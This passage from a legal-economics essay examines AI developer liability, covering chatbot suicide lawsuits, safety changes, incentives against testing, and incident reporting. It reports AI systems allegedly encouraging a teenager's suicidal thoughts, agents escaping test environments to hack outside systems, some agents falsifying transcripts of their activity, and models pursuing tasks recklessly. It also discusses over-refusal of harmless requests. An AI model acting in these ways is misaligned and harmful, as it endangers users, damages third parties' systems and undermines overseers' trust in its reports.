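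Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case mainly on free speech grounds, and Google argued that it had neither designed nor run the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but let the rest of the case go ahead. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech. She accepted that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the conversations.

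A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether the law would offer a remedy if they were. Judge Conway therefore never decided whether Character.AI had been careful. The company said publicly that it took safety seriously and pointed to protections it had added, such as a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a suicide prevention line.

By early January 2026 the defendants had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide it either. Conway's ruling remains influential, but it does not bind other courts. In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and put itself up for sale, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bankruptcy normally halts pending suits against a company and makes the people it injured wait alongside its other creditors.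 Later plaintiffs may therefore face the judgment-proof problem over ordinary injuries, long before any catastrophe.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the later suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened. They claim defective design and inadequate warnings, under strict liability and negligence, and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law.

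The Raines also allege that OpenAI cut planned safety testing for its GPT-4o model from months to one week to release the model before a Google announcement. In October 2025 they amended the complaint to accuse OpenAI of deliberately weakening its rules on conversations about self-harm. Proving deliberate misconduct would give them a much stronger claim to punitive damages.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death. It said the chatbot had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, he had been at risk for years before he used it, and he had broken terms of use that required parental consent and banned bypassing safeguards. Only the point about seeking help addresses whether OpenAI took enough care, since the others concern causation and Adam's conduct.

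*Raine* appears to have had no verdict by early December 2026, but more suits have followed. Seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in November 2025, four of them over suicides. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel had filed a dozen complaints by mid-October 2026 and were adding four more. One of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). California's courts are handling many of the suits in a single coordinated proceeding.

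Other plaintiffs complain of bad medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a case in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up the schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a pastor's allegation that the chatbot's advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism.

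State governments have also sued, on a different legal theory. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix explain that their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, so these cases depend less on how much care was reasonable than on what the company told the public. Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that 42 attorneys general had opened an investigation by June. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" and already had measures to protect users, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

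### What the companies changed, and when

| Date | Lawsuits and other pressure | What the company announced |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI: notices after an hour of use, clearer reminders that characters are not real, tighter limits on content for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI, and the Texas attorney general opens an investigation | Character.AI: a separate model for teenagers and a plan for parental controls |
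| Early August 2025 | Press reports on users' delusions and emotional dependence | OpenAI: reminders to take breaks and work on detecting distress |
| Late August 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI: an admission that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and a plan for parental controls |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands information from seven companies, and the Senate holds a hearing | OpenAI: a plan to estimate users' ages, then the launch of parental controls with alerts to parents about acute distress |
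| October 2025 | California enacts a companion chatbot law, and senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI: an end to open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect | OpenAI: age estimation begins in ChatGPT |

The dates strongly suggest that the suits had some effect. OpenAI published its admission about long conversations on the day the Raines sued and released parental controls about five weeks later, but it had announced its work on detecting distress three weeks before the suit. Character.AI announced its first safety package on the day Garcia sued, so its staff must have prepared at least some of it earlier, perhaps because they expected the suit or because reporters were already asking about Setzer's death.

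Character.AI's largest change looks more like a response to regulation than to lawsuits. The company ended open-ended chat for minors a year after Garcia sued and five months after Conway's ruling, but only one day after senators introduced their bill. When it explained the decision, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. Since January 2026, a new California law has also required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors to take breaks. Negligence law alone cannot explain why companies keep some of these safeguards, since fairly precise rules now require them.

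Meta offers a rough comparison. In August 2025 it began training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm with teenagers, under pressure from a Reuters investigation of its internal chatbot rules and a Senate inquiry rather than a suit over a death. Bad publicity and political attention can evidently produce similar changes by themselves.

The suits also helped to create that attention. Garcia and Matthew Raine both testified at the Senate hearing in September 2025, and Garcia supported the California bill. The most plausible account is that the suits brought the changes forward and made them larger, partly by giving legislators and reporters detailed stories to act on. A suit can therefore change a company's behaviour without the company estimating what a jury would award. This makes the changes weaker support for the deterrence theory than they appear, because the theory depends on companies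 adjusting their care to the expected damages.

Conway's ruling showed every chatbot maker that a product liability claim could survive a motion to dismiss, which raised the expected liability for carelessness across the industry. If companies were following their legal odds closely, OpenAI should have acted soon afterwards, but it introduced parental controls only after a family had sued it. Such features take months to build, so the delay is not conclusive, but it suggests that a company responds more to its own lawsuit than to a rival's.

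### Too much care, or too little?

The best evidence of over-compliance comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in October 2025 that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. He promised to relax the restrictions and to allow erotica for verified adults, a feature OpenAI then postponed. OpenAI's use of age estimation also burdens some adults, because users whose age is in doubt get the teenage version of ChatGPT until they prove that they are over 18.

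Adults' annoyance at the restrictions does not prove over-compliance, because the restrictions may still be worth their cost. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the restrictions cost each of the 800 million users ten cents a year in lost usefulness, the total would be $80 million a year. US transport regulators value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so by that measure the restrictions would be worthwhile if they prevented seven deaths a year. Nobody has published an estimate of how many deaths they prevent.

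Refusals of harmless requests are no clearer a sign that lawsuits have changed developers' behavior. In 2023, before any of these suits, Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, a set of safe questions that models tend to refuse. A refusal today may come from crude safety training rather than the developer's fear of being sued. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 is also ambiguous. The model featured heavily in the suits, and some adults were strongly attached to it, but OpenAI said it withdrew the model because only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

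In January 2026, while defending these cases, OpenAI also launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records to the chatbot. A company that had become excessively afraid of injury claims would probably not have launched such a risky product.

Evidence of under-compliance comes mostly from plaintiffs. The Raines' allegation about a week of testing has some independent support. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI employees felt rushed through the tests for GPT-4o. OpenAI acknowledged that the period was stressful for staff but denied cutting corners. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, five months before Garcia sued. OpenAI already owed a general duty of care then, but no family had yet invoked it to sue a chatbot maker over a death. If the allegation is true, the threat of liability under that duty was too remote to stop OpenAI from rushing the tests.

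In their October 2026 complaints, the attorneys general allege that the problem persists. According to Bernard and Hendrix's summary, the attorneys general accuse OpenAI of rushing from one model release to the next with insufficient safety testing, despite warnings from whistleblowers. They also call several of its safety measures a façade and some of its guardrails easy to get around. The accusations are untested, and OpenAI has an interest in disputing all of them, but they fit a pattern that Krawiec's work on compliance programmes would predict. Parents, reporters and juries can see a parental control, but a longer test before release delays revenue, and outsiders don't see it unless a lawsuit exposes the schedule.

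The companies could therefore be taking too much care over some visible features and too little over testing. The average of the two would be a poor measure of how well the law is working.

### What developers tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public must warn investors about its main risks, so securities filings are a useful guide to how managers describe their legal exposure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), required for its stock market debut, became public on 26 October. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks to the business.

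Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reported, from an earlier look at the prospectus, that Anthropic told investors customers and users might sue over the actions of rogue agents and that the legal framework for such claims was uncertain. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that Anthropic limits its liability in its contracts but warned that these limits might not be "enforceable or adequate". The company does not know whether courts will treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else, or when those actions legally bind the person who deployed the agent. Conway's ruling on a companion app does not settle any of these questions.

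In the situation Anthropic describes, it cannot state the odds that are treated as known in Calfee and Craswell's model, or even say which body of law would supply the standard. An extra month of testing might still be worthwhile, but Anthropic's managers could not calculate its legal benefit the way managers do in the model.

Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Its insurance had already failed to cover the full cost of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Sellers adds that Anthropic disclosed an investigative demand from the FTC and some promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

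These warnings are weak evidence that liability has changed Anthropic's conduct. Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company failed to mention, and adding a paragraph is easy, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. According to the prospectus, Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated mission of responsible AI development. If such a company tests more than the law seems to demand, the reason could be its own aims rather than expected damages.

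Comparable filings are scarce. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for its own stock market debut, so the public could not then compare its warnings with Anthropic's. Microsoft, a longtime major investor in OpenAI, has warned in its annual reports that problems with AI could bring liability and harm its reputation. These warnings are general and don't indicate the amounts.

### Do the suits reach catastrophic risk?

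So far, lawsuits have mainly changed how developers handle harms that people already sue over. Families who sue over a chatbot usually have the transcript and know which company made the product, so a lawsuit after a death is now fairly likely. Parental controls and age checks reduce the number of such cases, but they would not stop a criminal from using a model to write a computer worm or an AI agent from breaking out of a test environment.

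Some of the changes could also help with other dangers. OpenAI's alerts to parents rely on automated monitoring of conversations and on staff who review the worst ones, and a company can use similar methods to look for people planning an attack. The allegation about the shortened tests could matter even more, because if a jury found that one week of testing was careless, every frontier AI developer would have a reference point for testing its next release, whatever danger the tests were meant to find. A settlement in *Raine* would prevent the jury from making that finding.

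Plaintiffs are also beginning to sue over violence against other people. A woman suing over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. A developer would probably make the same arguments after a terrorist used its model, so a ruling on foreseeability here would be a better guide to how courts would treat catastrophic misuse than any of the self-harm cases.

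Lawsuits also address rogue agents. The attorneys general cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident in which its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Iowa has added a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has rejected the idea that agents simply "break loose" and suggested that developers, or the users who instruct the agents, would be liable.

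The most direct attempt to apply a vague standard to catastrophic risk is Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (November 2026). In it, four advocacy groups ask a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They allege that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they neither understand nor control. Their evidence includes recent break-ins by AI agents and the companies' own statements, such as Anthropic's warning to investors about uninsurable catastrophes.

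The statute they rely on forbids "unfair" business practices, a word at least as vague as "reasonable". It does not let private plaintiffs collect damages, and it requires them to show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups that object mainly to a future disaster. A court order could restrain the companies before a catastrophe, when damages would still be zero. But the judge would have to decide how much risk is unfair without an actual injury, which courts normally use to decide what a general duty requires.

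## When does uncertainty reward not testing and not telling?

In Calfee and Craswell's model, more care can only improve a firm's odds in court, but testing may worsen them. Although a test may reveal a danger in time for the developer to fix it, it also leaves documents that injured people can use against the company. A developer that found a danger through testing may therefore be easier to sue than one that never tested.

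### How a test result can be worth less than nothing

Suppose a test shows that users can easily talk a model into writing a computer worm. The developer releases the model anyway, and a criminal uses it to write one. The victims sue and obtain the test report through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The report helps them prove causation because it shows that the model could write a worm. It also shows that the developer knew about the danger, so the jury may award punitive damages as well as compensation.

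A test can be good for the public and bad for the developer, as an example with invented figures shows. A new model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw. If it does, there is a 5% chance of a $1 billion disaster, so the expected harm is $50 million. A $1 million test would reveal the flaw, and repairing it would cost $30 million. If the developer has not tested, victims of a disaster have a 20% chance of winning in court. If it has tested, found the flaw and released the model unrepaired, the victims' chance rises to 80%, and the court triples any award to punish the developer.

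Without the test, the developer's expected liability is $1 million (10% × 5% × 20% × $1 billion). The test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding the flaw. If it does, the developer would choose the $30 million repair, because releasing the flawed model would cost it $120 million in expected damages. Testing and any repair therefore cost the developer $4 million on average, $3 million more than not testing, even though they would prevent $5 million of expected harm.

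If nobody outside the company could ever see the test result, the developer could ignore it and would lose no more than the $1 million the test cost. The other $2 million of the loss comes from creating a record that outsiders might see.

When a flaw is impractical to repair, punitive damages for ignoring a known danger give a developer another reason to avoid learning of it. Suppose the only remedy is to abandon a model worth $200 million. A developer that found the flaw would release the model anyway, and its expected liability would rise from $10 million to $120 million. Without punitive damages, it would rise only to $40 million.

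Bad news can hurt sales and attract scrutiny, so companies have reasons to avoid it even if nobody sues. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits strengthens those reasons, perhaps especially in AI. Makers of cars and chemicals answer to federal agencies that can demand tests or recalls, while American AI developers face no comparable regulator. In the EU, the AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models. Ramakrishnan does not think AI companies care only about profit, but considers it equally unwise to assume they are much more selfless than other manufacturers.

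The stakes are also higher than for an ordinary product, because a few companies have most of the expertise and the best models. If those companies do not investigate a danger, quite possibly nobody else can.

### What happened with toxic chemicals

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, found the same incentive in American lawsuits over chemicals. People exposed to a chemical may develop cancer decades later, and to win they need scientific research showing that the chemical can cause their disease. Some of that research can't be done, because it would mean deliberately giving people a suspected poison. But much of it consists of basic laboratory tests that the manufacturer could have run but didn't. Courts held both kinds of missing evidence against the victims. Victims and government laboratories could seldom afford to run the missing tests themselves,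 so a manufacturer that did no research could usually avoid liability, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

The reward for testing was much less reliable. Some states let a manufacturer escape liability if its research had been "state of the art", but others did not, and plaintiffs could usually choose where to sue. Even in a state that allowed this defence, a jury might decide that the research had fallen slightly short. The manufacturer would then lose the defence, and the plaintiff could still use any bad results against it.

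Here vagueness discourages testing. If a company knew exactly how much testing would protect it from liability, it could do that much and stop. When it doesn't know, it may pay for a thorough testing programme that produces damaging documents, and still be held liable.

Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals then in commerce. This fits the argument but does not prove it, because toxicity tests are expensive and can take years. Wagner blames liability rules only in part, along with market and regulatory failures. Wagner also notes that apparently nobody had measured how those rules affected testing for slow-acting harms.

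The argument is also limited to harms that are hard to trace. When an injury follows immediately, or is so unusual that only one product could have caused it, victims can often prove their case without the manufacturer's research. AI developers face both harms that are easy to trace and harms that are hard to trace. A family with a chatbot transcript can show what the model said, whatever tests the company ran. But if a model made millions of users slightly more anxious over several years, victims would need studies much like those Wagner's cancer patients lacked.

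### Does strict liability solve the problem?

Shavell (1992) reaches a more optimistic conclusion in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, finding that strict liability gives a company the right incentive to learn about the risks it creates. The illustration above gives the same result if the developer always pays for a disaster. Remaining ignorant then costs it $5 million on average and testing costs $4 million, so it tests.

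Under negligence, a company's incentive to investigate risk depends on what the court judges. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, explain that Shavell compared rules under which courts consider only the care a company took with rules under which they also consider whether it should have learned more. Only some of these rules produce the right amount of investigation. In a separate article, Shavell and Louis Kaplow found that negligence can encourage too much investigation. A company that learns exactly what due care requires can meet the standard and avoid all liability, so the knowledge can be worth more to the company than to society.

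Wagner objects that Shavell's result for strict liability wrongly assumes that victims can get the evidence elsewhere. Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they still have to prove that the product hurt them. In the illustration, the developer tests only if it would otherwise have to pay for more than 80% of disasters. Shavell's conclusion is therefore more convincing than Wagner's only for harms that are easy to trace.

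Insurance can make even a free test unattractive. In the illustration, an insurer that expected to pay for every disaster would charge $5 million to cover an untested model. A developer that ran a free test would usually learn that its model was safe and owe nothing, but one time in ten it would face a $30 million repair. Testing is cheaper on average, at $3 million, but a cautious company might prefer the certain $5 million. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that this gamble, which they call "classification risk", can give a company a reason to stay ignorant under either strict liability or negligence. Their result depends on the company's dislike of risk, so it probably applies better to a small AI company than to one that could easily pay for the repair.

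### Releasing a model without logs

How a developer releases a model also affects what evidence will exist. Publishing the weights makes misuse more likely, but it leaves no usage logs for victims to demand, so a lawsuit over any particular misuse is harder to win.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could make this incentive worse. A developer sued for negligence risks a jury finding that the release was careless. A jury does not have to decide that under strict liability, so the developer benefits from the missing logs without that risk. Internal warnings could still hurt the developer under strict liability, because a jury that learned the company had ignored a danger could award punitive damages or more for pain and suffering.

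This argument about incentives does not establish why any particular company has published weights. Developers may also publish them to attract users or to help outside researchers, including those who study safety.

### When a record of testing helps

Developers have an incentive to test if not knowing the risks would cost them enough. A court can raise that cost by treating the failure to test as careless in itself. Showing that other companies also skip the test is not a complete defence. In a well-known 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault because the boat had no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at risk. A victim could make the same argument about a cheap safety test that no AI company runs.

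The victim of an untested model must still prove causation, but some courts have relaxed that requirement when the defendant's own fault destroyed the evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, although a county inspector had warned the hotel three times. Nobody saw how they drowned, so the family could not show that a lifeguard would have saved them. The California Supreme Court still ruled for the family. A lifeguard might have saved the swimmers and would have been a witness. Similarly, a safety test can prevent an accident and help explain one.

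If courts reasoned this way about AI, a developer could not count on ignorance to protect it. But the hotel had broken a clear safety rule and ignored repeated warnings. A developer that skipped a test that no rule required would have a better chance of keeping the ordinary burden of proof on the victims.

Good records can also persuade a jury that a company was careful. In the cases Ramakrishnan found, AI developers defended themselves by saying that they had taken reasonable precautions. None argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. In *Raine*, the family alleges that OpenAI rushed its tests, and the company answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly and that the model had passed. A developer with no test records would find it hard to make that defence.

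*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that thorough documentation gives responsible developers a competitive advantage. It relies partly on research by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers about nuclear security. Decker and Rauhut concluded that a nuclear operator with well-documented safety management could significantly reduce its liability and find insurance and financing more easily. Kierans and colleagues also point to aviation, where software makers must document their work throughout a program's life so that authorities can audit it. They believe these requirements helped innovation by making liability more predictable.

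Both comparisons apply less well to a developer deciding whether to create a record at all. Regulators require aviation software makers to keep records. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American nuclear operators' liability for an accident, which limits how much a damaging document can cost them. The two industries are better evidence for requiring documentation than for the claim that AI companies will benefit from volunteering it.

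Safety records do not always help. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japanese officials and companies followed formal safety procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge", so the paperwork looked orderly while serious dangers remained. Similar records might help an AI company in court, but only until a plaintiff found an email showing that an engineer had raised the problem.

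A developer usually gains from a record of finding a danger and fixing it, and loses from a record of finding one and releasing the model anyway. It must decide whether to test before it knows which record it will create. Testing is therefore most attractive where the developer expects good news or a cheap repair, and least attractive for dangers that might force it to withdraw the model, which may well include those that matter most to the public.

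### What trials bring to light

Documents that make testing risky for a developer can be valuable to everyone else. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argued in 2022 that negligence has an advantage over strict liability for this reason. As Ramakrishnan explains the argument, a victim who has to prove carelessness must investigate how the company managed its risks, which precautions it considered and why it rejected them, while a victim who can win without proving fault has less reason to look. The evidence may embarrass the company or prompt a regulator to act, so one lawsuit can improve behaviour well beyond the case.

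Ramakrishnan cites some support from other industries. A 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds found that lawyers for injured people helped bring about car recalls through their own investigations. Several studies have also found that lawsuits deter companies more by damaging their reputations than by costing them money.

Ramakrishnan accepts that the argument has force but still favours sending obvious malfunctions straight to a jury. It may be unfair to make someone with a strong claim pay for a long investigation for the public's benefit. Victims have another reason to investigate, since proof of outrageous conduct can increase their award. Many of the complaints against OpenAI describe its internal testing in detail, even though the plaintiffs also bring strict liability claims, which do not require proof of carelessness.

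These benefits to the public are uncertain, however. Most cases settle, as *Garcia* did, and the internal documents may then never become public. A trial that does reveal what developers knew can also discourage future testing, because each time a plaintiff wins with an internal safety report, other companies learn that such reports are dangerous to write.

### What developers have reported

Reporting duties can show how developers behave when they know about an incident but the law is unclear about whether they must disclose it. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) examines how OpenAI handled several break-ins by its own AI agents.

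In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and some falsified the transcripts of their activity. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and reported it to the AI Office. But it did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a third incident, a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

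The Act's wording leaves room for doubt about all three. Its definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular use, such as a medical device, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. LawAI thinks "property" probably means physical objects. On that reading, OpenAI had no duty to report even the attack on Hugging Face, because it caused no physical damage.

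The Commission reads the duty more broadly to include serious cybersecurity breaches, as does the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. Neither the Commission's reading nor the code binds a court, and it is not settled how bad a breach must be to count as serious. It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that the developer uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI released it while the incident was under way, which gave the AI Office a stronger claim to a report.

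LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. That is plausible, but there is no public evidence of OpenAI's reasons. It may have judged the incident too minor to report, or read the duty narrowly in good faith. Both the RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents happened before the Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026, so they are weak evidence of how companies will behave once they can be fined for not reporting.

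A company may disclose embarrassing facts despite the legal risk, as Anthropic did in 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, it disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

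If a Claude model did serious damage in a similar way, victims could cite that assessment to show that Anthropic had known of the danger. Anthropic published it anyway. It might have done so because of its stated mission, its reputation or a belief that openness would help in court. The disclosures alone don't show which, but they are evidence against the view that fear of lawsuits always keeps developers silent.

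They are weaker evidence about tests that nobody else could discover. The owners of a hacked system may have their own records of the attack, so a developer that stays silent about the attack risks exposure. It runs much less risk if it keeps quiet about a worrying result from a private test, and almost none if it never runs the test. Outsiders can count only the incidents that companies disclose, not those they keep to themselves or never detect.

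California's SB 53 shows how a reporting duty can reward ignorance. Large developers must send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But, as LawAI points out, they have to summarise only the assessments they choose to make, so a developer can tell the state less by investigating less. The duty to report individual incidents also has gaps. A developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. When a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the developer has to report it only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is hard to judge with confidence.

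### Extra damages and compulsory testing

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make silence more expensive by requiring a developer to pay extra damages if it loses a lawsuit over a harm it failed to discover and disclose. In the illustration, where victims of an untested model win 20% of the time, the court would have to award more than $4 billion for the $1 billion disaster before testing became worthwhile. A developer with only $3 billion could not pay that much, so the threat would not persuade it to test.

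A milder version would spare developers that took reasonable measures to find and disclose the harm. This would be fairer to a company that looked carefully and missed something, but developers would again have to guess how much investigation a court would consider reasonable.

Legislatures could also impose extra damages on developers that had not hired competent, independent testers. Ramakrishnan suggests that directors and senior officers who had failed to hire them could be personally liable after a catastrophe. Outside testers make it harder for a company to avoid looking for risks, but they also create more documents for plaintiffs to find. Because testers have ties to developers, a law would need to define independence carefully.

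Personal liability might also deter directors less than it appears to. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only thirteen cases in 25 years in which outside directors had to pay out of their own pockets, largely because companies buy insurance for them. A legislature that wanted personal liability to deter directors would probably have to limit that insurance.

Wagner proposed that if a chemical manufacturer had not run a minimum set of tests, courts should presume that its product had caused the victim's illness unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. A manufacturer that had run a comprehensive set of tests and found little risk would be immune from suit, even if later research showed that the product was harmful. Wagner would give companies five to ten years' notice and preferably have a panel of scientists choose the minimum tests, because a vague requirement would recreate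 the uncertainty that discourages testing.

The minimum testing in Wagner's plan might be only one or two short laboratory studies. Wagner admits that a company with a worrying first result would have little legal reason to investigate further, since victims would still need much stronger evidence to win. For AI, even the minimum would be hard to set. A test that revealed dangerous hacking skills in last year's models may be too easy for this year's, and scientists do not agree on how to test whether a model would resist human control. In a later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), Wagner argues more broadly that liability rules should require companies to investigate rigorously what they have chosen not to know.

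LawAI recommends that California require developers to report events that are relatively easy to recognise, such as the theft of unreleased weights or a cyberattack by a model acting on its own, even if no one was hurt. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they couldn't avoid reporting them by failing to look. The word "reasonable" leaves some uncertainty here too, but the state could examine the procedures before a disaster, and victims would not have to prove that a missing procedure had caused their injuries.

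### Protecting people and reports

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff who manage the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. This makes it harder to hide a bad test result, but employees cannot reveal the result of a test that nobody ran. Managers who expect bad results to leak also have one more reason not to test. Whistleblower protection therefore works better alongside a duty to test, because staff can then also report that the company skipped a required test.

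Lawmakers could instead make disclosure less risky for developers by limiting the use of safety reports in court. American law does this in aviation, where plaintiffs cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages. Under the EU's code of practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that the EU could go further and shield companies from sanctions when they report incidents, or at least promise to treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

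The main difficulty is deciding how much to protect. If the protection covers only the report sent to the regulator, plaintiffs can still demand the test results behind it, and the developer has almost as much reason as before not to run the test. If it also covers the test results, victims may lose their best evidence of carelessness, and a developer could shield a damaging document by attaching it to a report. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules can fully remove the incentive to stay ignorant. He wants developers to have a legal duty to investigate, and independent parties to have the power to check their work before anyone is hurt.

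## When does uncertainty lead firms to lobby instead?

A developer that dislikes a legal duty can also try to change it. Baker and Raskolnikov explain why even a company that cares only about its average profit may want a vague duty clarified, and may accept a stricter one in exchange. Their result depends on targeted enforcement, under which a large violation is more likely to bring a penalty than a small one.

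### Why vagueness costs a firm money

In the model, a firm chooses how much effort *x* to put into complying, at a cost of *c*(*x*). The regulator later decides that the law required *a*, which the firm could not know in advance. A firm that did enough pays nothing more. A firm that fell short faces a sanction *S*, and the chance of it equals the shortfall, *a* − *x*. The firm's expected cost is therefore

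*c*(*x*) + *S* × the average of max(*a* − *x*, 0).

The last term is zero whenever the firm meets the standard, by any margin. If the possible standards spread further apart while their average stays the same, the strict ones therefore cost the firm more, but the lenient ones save it nothing. The firm cannot fully make up for this loss by adjusting its effort.

In a hypothetical example, a developer measures its safety work on a new model in points from 0 to 100. Reaching *x* points costs $10,000 × *x*², so 50 points cost $25 million. The sanction is $200 million, and each point below the legal standard raises the chance of the sanction by one percentage point. If the developer knows that the standard is 50, it does 50 points of work and pays no sanction.

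If the standard is equally likely to be 30 or 70, the developer still does 50 points of work, because one more would cost slightly more than the $1 million it saves in expected sanctions. But half the time it is 20 points short and faces a 20% chance of a sanction, which adds $20 million on average. Vagueness raises its total cost to $45 million without making the model safer. A clear standard of 67 points would cost just under $45 million, so the developer would prefer it to a vague standard that averages 50.

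Some survey evidence fits this prediction. The accounting firm Grant Thornton asked 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions whether they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. Three quarters said yes, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Columbia Law School's *Companies Dislike Uncertainty, Now We Know Why*. Governments were negotiating new limits on tax avoidance at the time, and the outcome was uncertain. But saying yes didn't commit the respondents to paying more, and cautious managers might have given the same answer without targeted enforcement.

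### When a firm does not mind vagueness

Without targeting, more uncertainty can help the firm or hurt it. Suppose the fine is $60 million for any shortfall, large or small. The developer pays $25 million to meet a clear standard of 50. Under the vague standard, it does 30 points of work and risks the fine, which costs it $39 million on average. If the fine is only $30 million, the same choice costs $24 million on average, and the developer slightly prefers the vague standard.

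Negligence law resembles this second case when courts award full damages, because a slightly careless company then owes as much as a grossly careless one. It resembles targeted enforcement if victims are more likely to sue over gross carelessness. Penalties that grow with the violation, such as punitive damages for recklessness, have the same effect as targeting. Both selective lawsuits and such penalties are plausible after an AI disaster, so vague standards probably do leave frontier developers worse off, though this doesn't necessarily follow from the model.

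Uncertainty about the chance of an inspection or the size of the sanction makes no difference to a firm that cares only about averages. A company that cannot pay the largest awards may even prefer uncertainty. If awards of $2 billion and $18 billion are equally likely, the average award is $10 billion, but a developer with only $10 billion would pay $6 billion on average.
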